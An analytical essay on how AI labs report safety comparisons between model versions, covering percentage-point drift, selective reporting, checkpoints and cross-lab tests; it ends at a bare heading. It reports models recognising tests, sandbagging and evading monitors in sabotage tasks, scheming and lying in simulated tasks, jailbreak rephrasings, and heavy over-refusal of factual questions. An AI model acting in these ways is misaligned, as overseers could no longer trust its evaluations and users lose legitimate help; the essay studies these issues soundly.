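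OpenAI also tested the simulation's realism by showing pairs of transcripts to Sol, one with the original work and one with Astra's simulated work, and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where perfect realism would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly hard for Sol to detect. But Astra may be better than Sol at spotting simulations, so this result does not rule out that Astra behaved well because it recognised the simulation.

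Making a test more realistic can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested. UK AISI built a more convincing simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in the standard version of the software. A lab could run its old and new models in both versions. If the new model's lead shrank in the more realistic one, awareness of being tested would be a likely explanation for the lead. If the lead stayed the same and the new model's suspicion had really fallen, better behaviour would be the more likely explanation.

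A more direct experiment would change the models' suspicion that they are being tested without changing the task. Researchers can sometimes find patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to an idea, and strengthen or weaken them while the model runs. If they could weaken the pattern for "this is a test" in both models, they could compare how the two then behave. They would also need to weaken an unrelated pattern to the same degree, because interfering with a network can change its behaviour for reasons other than test awareness. In the invented example of two models with the same habits, this experiment would raise both misbehaviour rates to 30%, and the new model's apparent lead of 20 points would disappear.

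## What a series of model-to-model differences leaves out

A lab can test two models fairly and still tell readers little if it publishes only the difference between their scores. Google publishes only this difference in the safety sections of the model cards for Gemini, its main family of AI models, although it reports general ability much more fully.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives scores on 18 capability benchmarks for the new model, its predecessor and three rivals. On a test of programming tasks in a computer terminal, 3.7 Flash scored 85.8%, compared with 78.0% for 3.6 Flash. The scores show that this gain took it past Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at 80.4%, but not past OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, at 87.4%. The content-safety table shows that 3.7 Flash broke Google's policies on text prompts 1.17 percentage points more often than 3.6 Flash did, but it doesn't give either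 model's violation rate or any results for rivals.

### One point at 2% and at 30%

A 1-point rise in the violation rate means 10,000 more violations per million prompts, whatever the starting rate. A model that goes from 2% to 3% has become noticeably worse, with 50% more violations than before. A rise from 30% to 31% is an increase of only about 3%, and the old rate is a much bigger problem than the change. The rise from 30% is also more likely to be chance. If a lab tests each model on 2,000 prompts, the margin of error for the difference is about 1 point when the rates are near 2% and nearly 3 points when they are near 30%.

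A published difference sets a minimum for one of the two missing rates, because no rate can be below zero. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that violations on text prompts fell by 10.4 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the older model must have broken policy on at least 10.4% of the test prompts, by the automated grader's count. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that violations on a test in several languages rose by 5.4 points, so the new model's rate must be at least 5.4%. If Google chose difficult prompts, as labs often do, the rates in ordinary use could be much lower.

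The differences set no useful upper limit, however. Here is what the 5.4-point rise would mean for three possible starting rates:

| 3.7 Flash's rate, if it was | 3.8 Flash's rate | Increase in violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4% | 270% |
| 10% | 15.4% | 54% |
| 30% | 35.4% | 18% |

Differences without rates are also easy to misread. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash that Google released in April 2025 had a violation rate 4.1 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text prompts and 9.6 points higher on prompts with images. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), reported that the new model "generates 4.1% more unsafe text". If the old rate was 10%, a 4.1% increase would bring it to 10.4%, while a 4.1-point increase would bring it to 14.1%, which is 41% more unsafe text. Google had explained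 that its figures were absolute changes, but it wrote them with a plain percent sign. Its cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash use the clearer "pp", for percentage points. If the table had included both rates, the mistake would have been hard to make.

### Three Flash models in six weeks

These comparisons can accumulate quickly. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, Google published cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. It built each model on the previous one and compared the two. This table shows each model's change from its predecessor in percentage points, starting with the change from 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Lower is better throughout.

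| Automated test | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.4 | −0.58 |
| Violations, several languages | −5.45 | −0.48 | +5.4 | −0.53 |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 | +2.19 |

Unjustified refusals rose with every release, by a larger amount each time, and Google described them as low in all three cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) also described them as low, after a rise of 0.8 points in the release before these. Without a published rate, nobody outside Google can check that description. It may well be accurate. If the rate started at 1%, a rise of 2.19 points would still leave the model answering about 97% of the borderline requests it should answer. But Google could also keep calling refusals low through any number of small increases.

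Google's wording also depends on the direction of the change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) used a fall of 5.45 points in violations across languages as part of its evidence that the new model "outperforms" its predecessor. When violations rose by 5.4 points six weeks later, Google DeepMind wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly" and concluded that 3.8 Flash was similar to 3.7 Flash on safety overall. Someone who read only the summaries would remember an improvement and a small setback, though the two changes nearly cancel.

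Changes can also be too small to support any ranking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that 3.1 Pro outperformed Gemini 3 Pro on both safety and tone, meaning how the model phrases its refusals. Violations rose by 0.10 points on text prompts and 0.11 points across languages, and fell by 0.33 points on prompts with images. Tone improved by 0.02 points. It would be more accurate to say that the two models performed about the same. Google's other statement, that the safety results were consistent with those for the earlier model, fits these figures much better.

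Even the baseline is sometimes unclear. The tables for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash show changes from the immediate predecessor, but a footnote in each gives the baseline for tone as Gemini 3 Flash, several releases earlier. Nearly the same footnote appears for 3.5 Flash, where it is correct, so Google probably copied it forward by mistake. Otherwise, the tone scores use a different baseline from the rest of the column.

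### Why the changes don't add up

In each card, Google warns that the results come from improved evaluations and "are not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. Because the tests keep changing, the table doesn't establish that three releases left Gemini Flash about as likely to break policy as before and 2.19 points more likely to refuse a harmless request.

Call the versions of the refusal test in the three cards A, B and C, and write A(3.6) for the rate of 3.6 Flash on version A. The sum is then

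[A(3.6) − A(3.5)] + [B(3.7) − B(3.6)] + [C(3.8) − C(3.7)]

If all three versions of the test were the same, the rates for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash would each be added once and subtracted once, leaving the difference between 3.8 and 3.5 Flash. But if Google changed the prompts or the grader between cards, A(3.6) and B(3.6) may differ, and the sum no longer measures the change on any single test.

The error can be large enough to turn a decline into an improvement. Suppose a lab releases three models with these violation rates:

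| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about drugs | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Prompts about weapons | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Average of the two | 6% | 7% | 7% |

The lab tests Model 2 for drug violations and reports a fall of 4 points. It then notices that Model 2 does badly on weapons, writes a weapons test, and reports a 3-point improvement for Model 3. Both reports are true, and adding them together gives a fall of 7 points, but the average rose by 1 point. It is sensible to aim each new test at the last model's weaknesses, but this makes the problem worse because such a test tends to favour the next model.

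Gemini's unjustified refusals could therefore actually have risen by more or less than 2.19 points since 3.5 Flash, or even fallen. Google already runs each new version of the test on the new model's immediate predecessor, so it could find out with little extra work by running the latest version on 3.5 Flash as well.

It did something like this in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), updated when the model left its preview stage, compares both the preview and the final version with Gemini 2.0 Flash:

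| Change from 2.0 Flash, in points | Preview | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Violations, prompts with images | +9.6 | +12.9 |

If Google had compared the final version only with the preview, it would have reported a rise of about 4.6 points on text prompts. Against the older baseline, the full rise since the last generation was 8.7 points. However, the preview's figures for text and images match those reported in April, so Google may have copied them from the earlier card instead of running the preview again on the updated tests.

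Publishing the rates themselves would help even when tests change. Anthropic gives rates for both Claude Fable 5.1 and the retested Claude Opus 5. A reader can compare the new Opus 5 rate with the one in an older card to see roughly how much the change of test matters. Readers can't do this for Gemini models, because Google's cards don't give a rate for any of them.

### Manual review and launch thresholds

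Google expects its automated scores to vary, so its staff also read the answers that the grader flagged and look for anything dangerous. For all six Gemini 3 models above, Google reports that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". Specialists outside the development team manually try to provoke each model into bad behaviour. Google's experts also set child safety thresholds that each model must meet before launch.

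The launch thresholds are the best protection against a slow decline because, unlike a comparison with the predecessor, they don't get easier to pass when the predecessor was bad. If Google keeps them where they are, repeated small regressions will eventually cause a model to fail. But Google reports having thresholds only for child safety, and it publishes neither the thresholds nor the models' scores. On its other content policies, the specialists found that each new Flash model's safety was similar to or better than its predecessor's, which is another comparison with a moving baseline. On problems outside the strict policies, Google has compared every Flash model since 3.5 with the same baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the only published result is that testers found no egregious concerns.

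Manual review helps decide whether a release is dangerous, but it also gives reason to doubt the scores. If most of the flagged answers behind a regression are false positives, many of the flags that disappear in an improvement may have been false positives too. Suppose the grader flags 6% of the old model's answers and 4% of the new one's, and real violations make up only 0.4 points of each figure. The 2-point drop then comes entirely from fewer false positives, and the new model is no safer. Google reports what its reviewers concluded about regressions but not whether they reviewed improvements in the same way.

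The card for 2.5 Flash gives a more informative review of the losses. Google DeepMind explained that the real losses were mostly answers to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, often in creative work such as historical fiction. The likely reason, it said, was that it had trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to engage with prompts that earlier models may have refused wrongly. The score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. In separate tests, on prompts that Google kept from the model's developers, the new model was about as safe as 2.0 Flash. These details let readers judge the trade-off for themselves. The Gemini 3 cards repeat the verdict on the losses without saying what kinds of answer were involved.

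### Safety conclusions inherited from an earlier model

For the most severe risks, Google sometimes goes further and bases its conclusion about a new model mainly on tests of an older one. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines a critical capability level for each danger it covers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, this is roughly the point at which a model would significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. The framework also sets a lower alert threshold to flag models that are getting close to that level.

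Google DeepMind calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level. It also tests again when it detects a large jump in ability. This assumption saves a lot of work, and it is reasonable as long as ability doesn't grow faster than the buffer allows.

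When a lab applies one model's test results to another model, the strength of the conclusion depends on how the two compare. Google tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and inferred that the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash was unlikely to reach any critical level. This is a strong argument because a weaker model is unlikely to do what a stronger one can't.

The argument for 3.6 Flash was weaker. Google DeepMind based its conclusion on February's tests of 3.1 Pro, which it called its "most generally capable model" at the time. Yet 3.6 Flash did better than 3.1 Pro on every capability benchmark in the same card. It scored 49% against 12% on long software engineering tasks, and 63.9% against 42.6% on machine learning engineering. Google acknowledged that 3.6 Flash excelled at coding and working as an agent, but judged that it was not materially more capable in the areas the framework covers. Those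 areas include machine learning research, so the machine learning engineering score needed more explanation than the card gives. Google did run extra cyberattack tests, because earlier Gemini 3 models had already reached the alert threshold there, and 3.6 Flash stayed below the critical level.

Tests of the next model gave some support to Google's judgement. In August, Google tested 3.7 Flash directly and found that it could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a full research project without human help. It did not reach the alert threshold for machine learning research. Since 3.7 Flash was built on 3.6 Flash and was better at most tasks, 3.6 Flash was probably below the threshold too.

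In the same tests, 3.7 Flash also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which 3.1 Pro had been below in February. Some of the experts who tested 3.7 Flash got accurate, usable information on every step of both scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the critical level, because average results were modest and the model needed expert steering to give certain details. The card doesn't show which Gemini model first reached the alert threshold. It could have been 3.7 Flash, or it could have been 3.5 or 3.6 Flash, for which Google had relied on the results for 3.1 Pro.

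Google published the card for 3.8 Flash twenty days after the one for 3.7 Flash, with a conclusion based on the August tests. As Google described it in February, the buffer supports assumptions about later models only where the tested model stayed below the alert threshold. But 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both weapons and cyberattacks, so in these two areas the case for 3.8 Flash depends on Google's finding that it was not materially more capable than 3.7 Flash. The card includes no figures for that finding and no mention of extra cyberattack tests like those Google reported for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash.

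A conclusion carried over from an earlier model also carries over any weakness in the original tests. Google found that 3.7 Flash could recognise when it was in a test environment. If this changed the model's behaviour in the August tests, the results would be a poor guide to both 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

Google's approach to severe risks is better in one respect than its approach to everyday content. For severe risks, it compared 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash directly with 3.1 Pro, and 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash, which had been through its own tests. It never based a conclusion on a comparison with a model that had itself been assessed only by comparison. This limits undetected drift to what a single comparison can miss. For everyday content, the baseline changes with every release, so missed changes can add up.

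Google also went back to full testing for its next generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It has separate assessments of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, each with a section on independent external testing, and it considers whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them. Testing every model this thoroughly would be hard to sustain at Google's release pace. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

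### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also lets developers reuse conclusions about an older model. AI companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the code. That demonstration rests partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

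A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" is also exempt from a transparency rule. The rule requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The exemptions make sense for a minor update, where a second full evaluation would be expensive and probably find little. But the public may then see the least evidence about the models whose safety claims rely most on a comparison.

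The choice of benchmarks matters a great deal. Gemini 3.6 Flash was far ahead of 3.1 Pro on software engineering, but Google considered the two comparable on severe risks. Google used its own framework and did not cite the EU rule, but a regulator applying that rule would also have to decide which scores count.

How well the rule protects against drift depends on which older models a developer may use for comparison. Suppose a new model counts as similar if it is at most 2% riskier than the one it is compared with. If every model has to be compared with one that passed a full evaluation, none can be more than 2% riskier than that model. If a model that qualified by similarity can serve as the comparison for the next, the tenth in the line can be about 20% riskier than the first (1.02⁹ ≈ 1.20), even though each step is within the limit.

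Medicine has long had this problem. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If the margin is 5 points, a drug that cures 78% of patients can pass against one that cures 80%, given a large enough trial. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, five such drops lower the cure rate to 70%, although every drug passed. Statisticians call this biocreep, and one remedy is to keep comparing new drugs with the best established treatment instead of the most recently approved one. In the United States, companies can sell many medical devices after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which may itself have been cleared in the same way. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant was cleared this way without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after unusually many patients had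 needed a second operation.

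## Choosing what to report

Before publishing a system card, a developer decides which older model to use as the baseline, which tests to include, which version of the new model to test and when to release the results. If it makes these choices after seeing the scores, it can produce a flattering comparison in which every number is correct. Outsiders can often see that a developer could have done this, but they can seldom tell whether it did, because they would need to know about the results it left out.

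### Twenty tests and no real change

Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a lab's new model is exactly as safe as its old one, and the lab compares them on 20 independent tests. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no significant difference, so the chance of at least one false result is

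1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Half of these false results favour the old model. The chance of at least one false *improvement* is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

| Independent tests | At least one significant difference | At least one significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

If a lab runs 20 tests comparing two models that don't differ, and counts a result as significant when chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, it will get one false result on average. A reader who sees all 20 results can allow for this. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that with 20 tests a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. But the correction has to use the number of tests the lab ran, and a reader knows only how many it published.

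Real safety tests aren't independent, because tests that share prompts or a grader tend to err in the same direction. This makes it less likely that at least one result is false than if the tests were independent, but false results tend to come in groups, and several false improvements together look like confirmation.

Leaving tests out can also reverse a result even when none of the differences in scores are due to chance. Suppose a new model does 1 point better than its predecessor on 15 tests and 4 points worse on the other five. Its average is a quarter of a point worse over all 20 tests, but 1 point better if the lab reports only the 15. A lab can have good reasons to drop a test, for example because every recent model gets nearly full marks, so a missing test is not evidence of concealment.

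### One card with two predecessors

In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) had two plausible baselines. One was o1-preview, an early release from the same series. The other was GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. The card gives scores for both, converted here into error rates:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, difficult harmful requests | 28.7% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
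| Violations, toxic conversations from a public collection | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Unjustified refusals, harmless requests that sound dangerous | 7.6% | 2.4% | 6.0% |

On difficult requests, o1 had 72% fewer violations than GPT-4o. But it had about a fifth more violations than o1-preview, and more than twice as many unjustified refusals. The increase in violations may be chance, since a gap of 1.4 points would be within the margin of error on a test of 1,000 prompts. OpenAI wrote, correctly, that the o1 models matched or outperformed GPT-4o, but readers have to check the table to learn that o1 scored worse than o1-preview, the model it replaced.

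The choice of metric had a similar effect on prompts that combine text and images. OpenAI wrote that o1 "improves on preventing overrefusals", and unjustified refusals did fall from 52% with GPT-4o to 4% with o1. The accompanying text doesn't mention that violations rose from 1% to 4%. Most users would probably accept that trade, given how often GPT-4o refused harmless requests, but OpenAI could have used the same two rows to report a decline in safety.

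Readers can judge a choice of baseline more easily when the developer explains it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline and explains that there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking. GPT-5.4's protections against misuse for cyberattacks build on those OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.3 Codex. But Codex is a coding product, so the last general reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, is the more natural comparison for most tests.

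### Testing one version and releasing another

Developers keep training a model until shortly before its release, so they also have to choose which checkpoint, or saved copy, to test. When OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, it warned in the original version of the model's card only that figures for the production model might vary slightly. Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of these tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. Roon was "not entirely sure" why the company had not communicated this better.

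Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, collected these exchanges and argued that OpenAI had failed to test the model it released. Mowshowitz had asked the company which results described the released o1, and received no substantive answer in the two days before publishing. On 19 December, OpenAI added an explanation to the card. It had run the ordinary safety tests on the released model, but had used a "near-final" checkpoint for external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke bad behaviour, and for its own tests of severe dangers such as help with weapons. Mowshowitz was right about the danger tests, but had wrongly suspected that the ordinary safety tests also used the earlier checkpoint.

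OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the later changes were small and the base model was the same. This is reasonable for a model's knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining. It is less convincing for tasks that depend on instruction following, which OpenAI had improved. Refusals can also change quickly late in training, as SecureBio found when it tested successive pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than GPT-6 Astra.

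The o1 case is not a clear example of selective reporting, because the earlier checkpoint made o1 look less capable than it was, which is bad for marketing. On a test of dangerous abilities, however, a low score helps a company argue that its model is safe to release. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the checkpoint for that reason. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, published the following month, states that red teaming and two tests of persuasion on human participants used an earlier checkpoint, and that everything else used the final model.

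Companies also sell several variants of a model under similar names. Critics said that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without separate safety results, and the system card from that launch names only GPT-5.4 Thinking in its title and introduction. Mowshowitz had made the same complaint about o1 pro in 2024. OpenAI's Pro versions use more computing power on each answer. If Pro and Thinking have the same weights, Thinking's results on refusals may well apply to Pro. Its results on dangerous abilities are less likely to apply, because extra reasoning can let a model finish tasks it would otherwise fail.

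### Publishing after the launch

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that there was still none on 9 April, a week after a Google DeepMind spokesperson first told them one was "forthcoming". The spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release, but did not answer when asked whether the company had given it to the British or American government institutes for testing. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. OpenAI was also late in 2025, publishing the model card for Deep Research weeks after the initial release.

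Google published a card too late for anyone to use it when deciding whether to adopt the model at launch. Late publication would bias the public record only if developers took longer to publish bad results than good ones, and two late cards are too few to tell whether they do.

### Twenty-seven attempts at one leaderboard

Outsiders can rarely count a developer's unpublished results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) did so for Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo-like scores. The researchers combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

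"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 between January and March. The paper found none from academic labs.

To measure the effect of this freedom, the team submitted two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was ordinary noise, since it corresponds to a win rate of only 52% and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer that could withdraw the lower score would have moved up four places without improving the model. With 27 identical copies and the same margins, the best would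 score about 21 points above the model's true level on average. Real variants also differ in quality. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had 27 private variants to choose from, but they did not have the variants' scores, so they could not show that Meta published the luckiest result. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. The votes there measure general preference rather than safety. A lab comparing its own models on its own safety tests has more freedom in choosing what to report than Meta had, because outsiders have no public record from which to count its attempts.

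### Studies of what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of disclosure, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. Most reported many tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a new model beat its predecessor because the test questions were in its training data.

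The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but comparing the two scores has the same weakness as comparing two years' system cards. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. The mix of companies also changed, and the team had to gather the information itself for six that did not submit a report. Cases where a company stopped disclosing a specific fact are better evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

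In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models to 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They scored the detail on seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

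The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The team found outside papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects, whereas a developer's report got a 0 for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the test was.

Their ten interviews with people at AI developers are more direct evidence of selective reporting. One interviewee said that, given the political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Another said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". A third party could not have learned this from the reports alone. But the interviewees were few and anonymous, and these remarks were not about safety training. Developers covered sensitive content most consistently, and that is the subject closest to the refusal tests in a system card.

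### When the sponsor's drug wins

Medicine has stronger evidence that the outcome of a comparison depends on who pays for it. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) covers 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and rated the sponsor's drug better in 27. If both drugs had an equal chance in every trial, the sponsor's drug would come out better in 27 or more of the 30 about once in 240,000 tries.

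Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions. According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*, all five trials funded by Eli Lilly found its drug Zyprexa better than Janssen's Risperdal, while three of the four funded by Janssen favoured Risperdal.

The review identified several ways this could happen without anyone inventing data. Some trials kept the rival drug below its most effective dose, or allowed doses high enough to cause extra side effects, much as a lab might undertune a baseline. Some made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. Reports often presented favourable results in detail and mentioned unfavourable ones in a sentence at the end, or not at all. Two companies can also both correctly report that their own drug is better, if each picks a measure on which its drug is stronger.

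Heres and colleagues stress that they could not prove these factors changed the results, and they thought most were too subtle to be deliberate attempts to mislead. In many respects, the sponsored trials were better run than the independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group.

The parallel with the drug trials is imperfect, because a lab that compares its new model with its old one makes both products. It still has a reason to favour the new one, which is usually the one it wants to sell. Readers of the drug trials could see that something was wrong because Lilly and Janssen each paid for trials against the other's drug. Readers of a lab's comparison would not have that warning sign, because no company has a commercial interest in showing that an old model is better than its successor. The nearest equivalent to a rival's trial is an outside test, such as the UK AI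 Security Institute's exercises, in which Astra did worse than Sol, although OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour had found the reverse.

### Regressions that labs do publish

Developers also publish results that make their new models look worse, as Google did for several Gemini models and Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI gave a regression unusual prominence when it launched GPT-6 Astra. One of the seven main points in its safety overview is that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. It could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously, although the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it had seen no sign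 of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

OpenAI could have left this out of the summary. Including it weakened another of the seven points, that Astra is better aligned than Sol, because the company's evidence for that point relies partly on a monitor that reads the models' reasoning. OpenAI's decision to include it is good evidence against the view that labs hide everything unfavourable.

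A lab can also disclose a regression in a way that readers are likely to miss. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's card included the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. It also reported weaker protection against malicious instructions hidden in the model's input, and poorer handling of self-harm. The Simula researchers complained that Anthropic had reported these declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

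Whether a headline is too reassuring is a matter of judgement, and Simula's own summary gives the sevenfold increase without the two rates behind it. Simula also criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about test material in its training data, which is easier to check, but still rated it ahead of OpenAI and Google on that subject.

Readers can roughly check how complete a card is by looking at its regressions. If a new model is no safer than its predecessor, about half of its scores should get worse, and the chance that 20 independent tests would all improve is about one in a million. So when a card reports 20 improvements and no regressions, either the model is better at nearly everything or the card leaves some results out, and readers can't tell which from the published scores alone.

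## Comparing with other developers' models

A developer chooses what goes into its system card, but it has much less control over what a rival or an independent tester finds. Comparisons with other developers' models can also show that a behavior shared by a lab's old and new models is unusual. If both models decline to answer half of all factual questions, comparing them shows no change, and the lab may need to test another company's model to notice that this rate is high.

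### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025).

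The Claude models stood out for how often they declined to answer. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and the Claude models declined as many as 70% of them. o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but made more false statements. On one set of short questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. An invented example with 100 questions shows how different such models can look:

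| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Willing model | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The cautious model makes less than a third as many errors, but when they answer, both models are right half the time. Which one is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Anthropic had compared only Opus 4 with Sonnet 4, the high refusal rate might have seemed normal, since both models had it.

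OpenAI also tested for scheming, using 13 simulated tasks that tempted a model to misbehave and then lie about it. In one, an agent could get a powerful tool only by promising not to use it. OpenAI ran each task 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more, and the two companies' models did almost equally well overall. But OpenAI had developed nearly all of these tasks by looking for ones that its own smaller reasoning models failed. That probably favoured the Claude models, so the near tie may slightly understate how well OpenAI's models did.

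The same bias affected a test of whether models keep to a developer's instructions when a user pushes against them. People had found prompts that got particular OpenAI models to break such instructions, and OpenAI gave Claude the same prompts word for word. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3, which OpenAI said it expected because the prompts targeted its own models. A lab's new model has the same advantage when the test is built from its predecessor's failures.

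An automated grader that works well on a lab's own models may work badly on a rival's, so someone needs to read the answers. In another test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by asking how people did something "in the past". The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from the grader's mistakes. It often failed to recognise a refusal phrased as a tactful redirection, and this affected Claude's scores most. When a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so, Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained the duty to treat applicants equally, but the grader marked this as a successful jailbreak.

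Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust model in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI said these weaknesses broadly matched those it was already working on.

Neither company presented the results as a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, since each lab knew its own models better and had different access to them. eWeek quotes Anthropic's team as calling the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature". Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba nevertheless wanted more labs to test each other's models.

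### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

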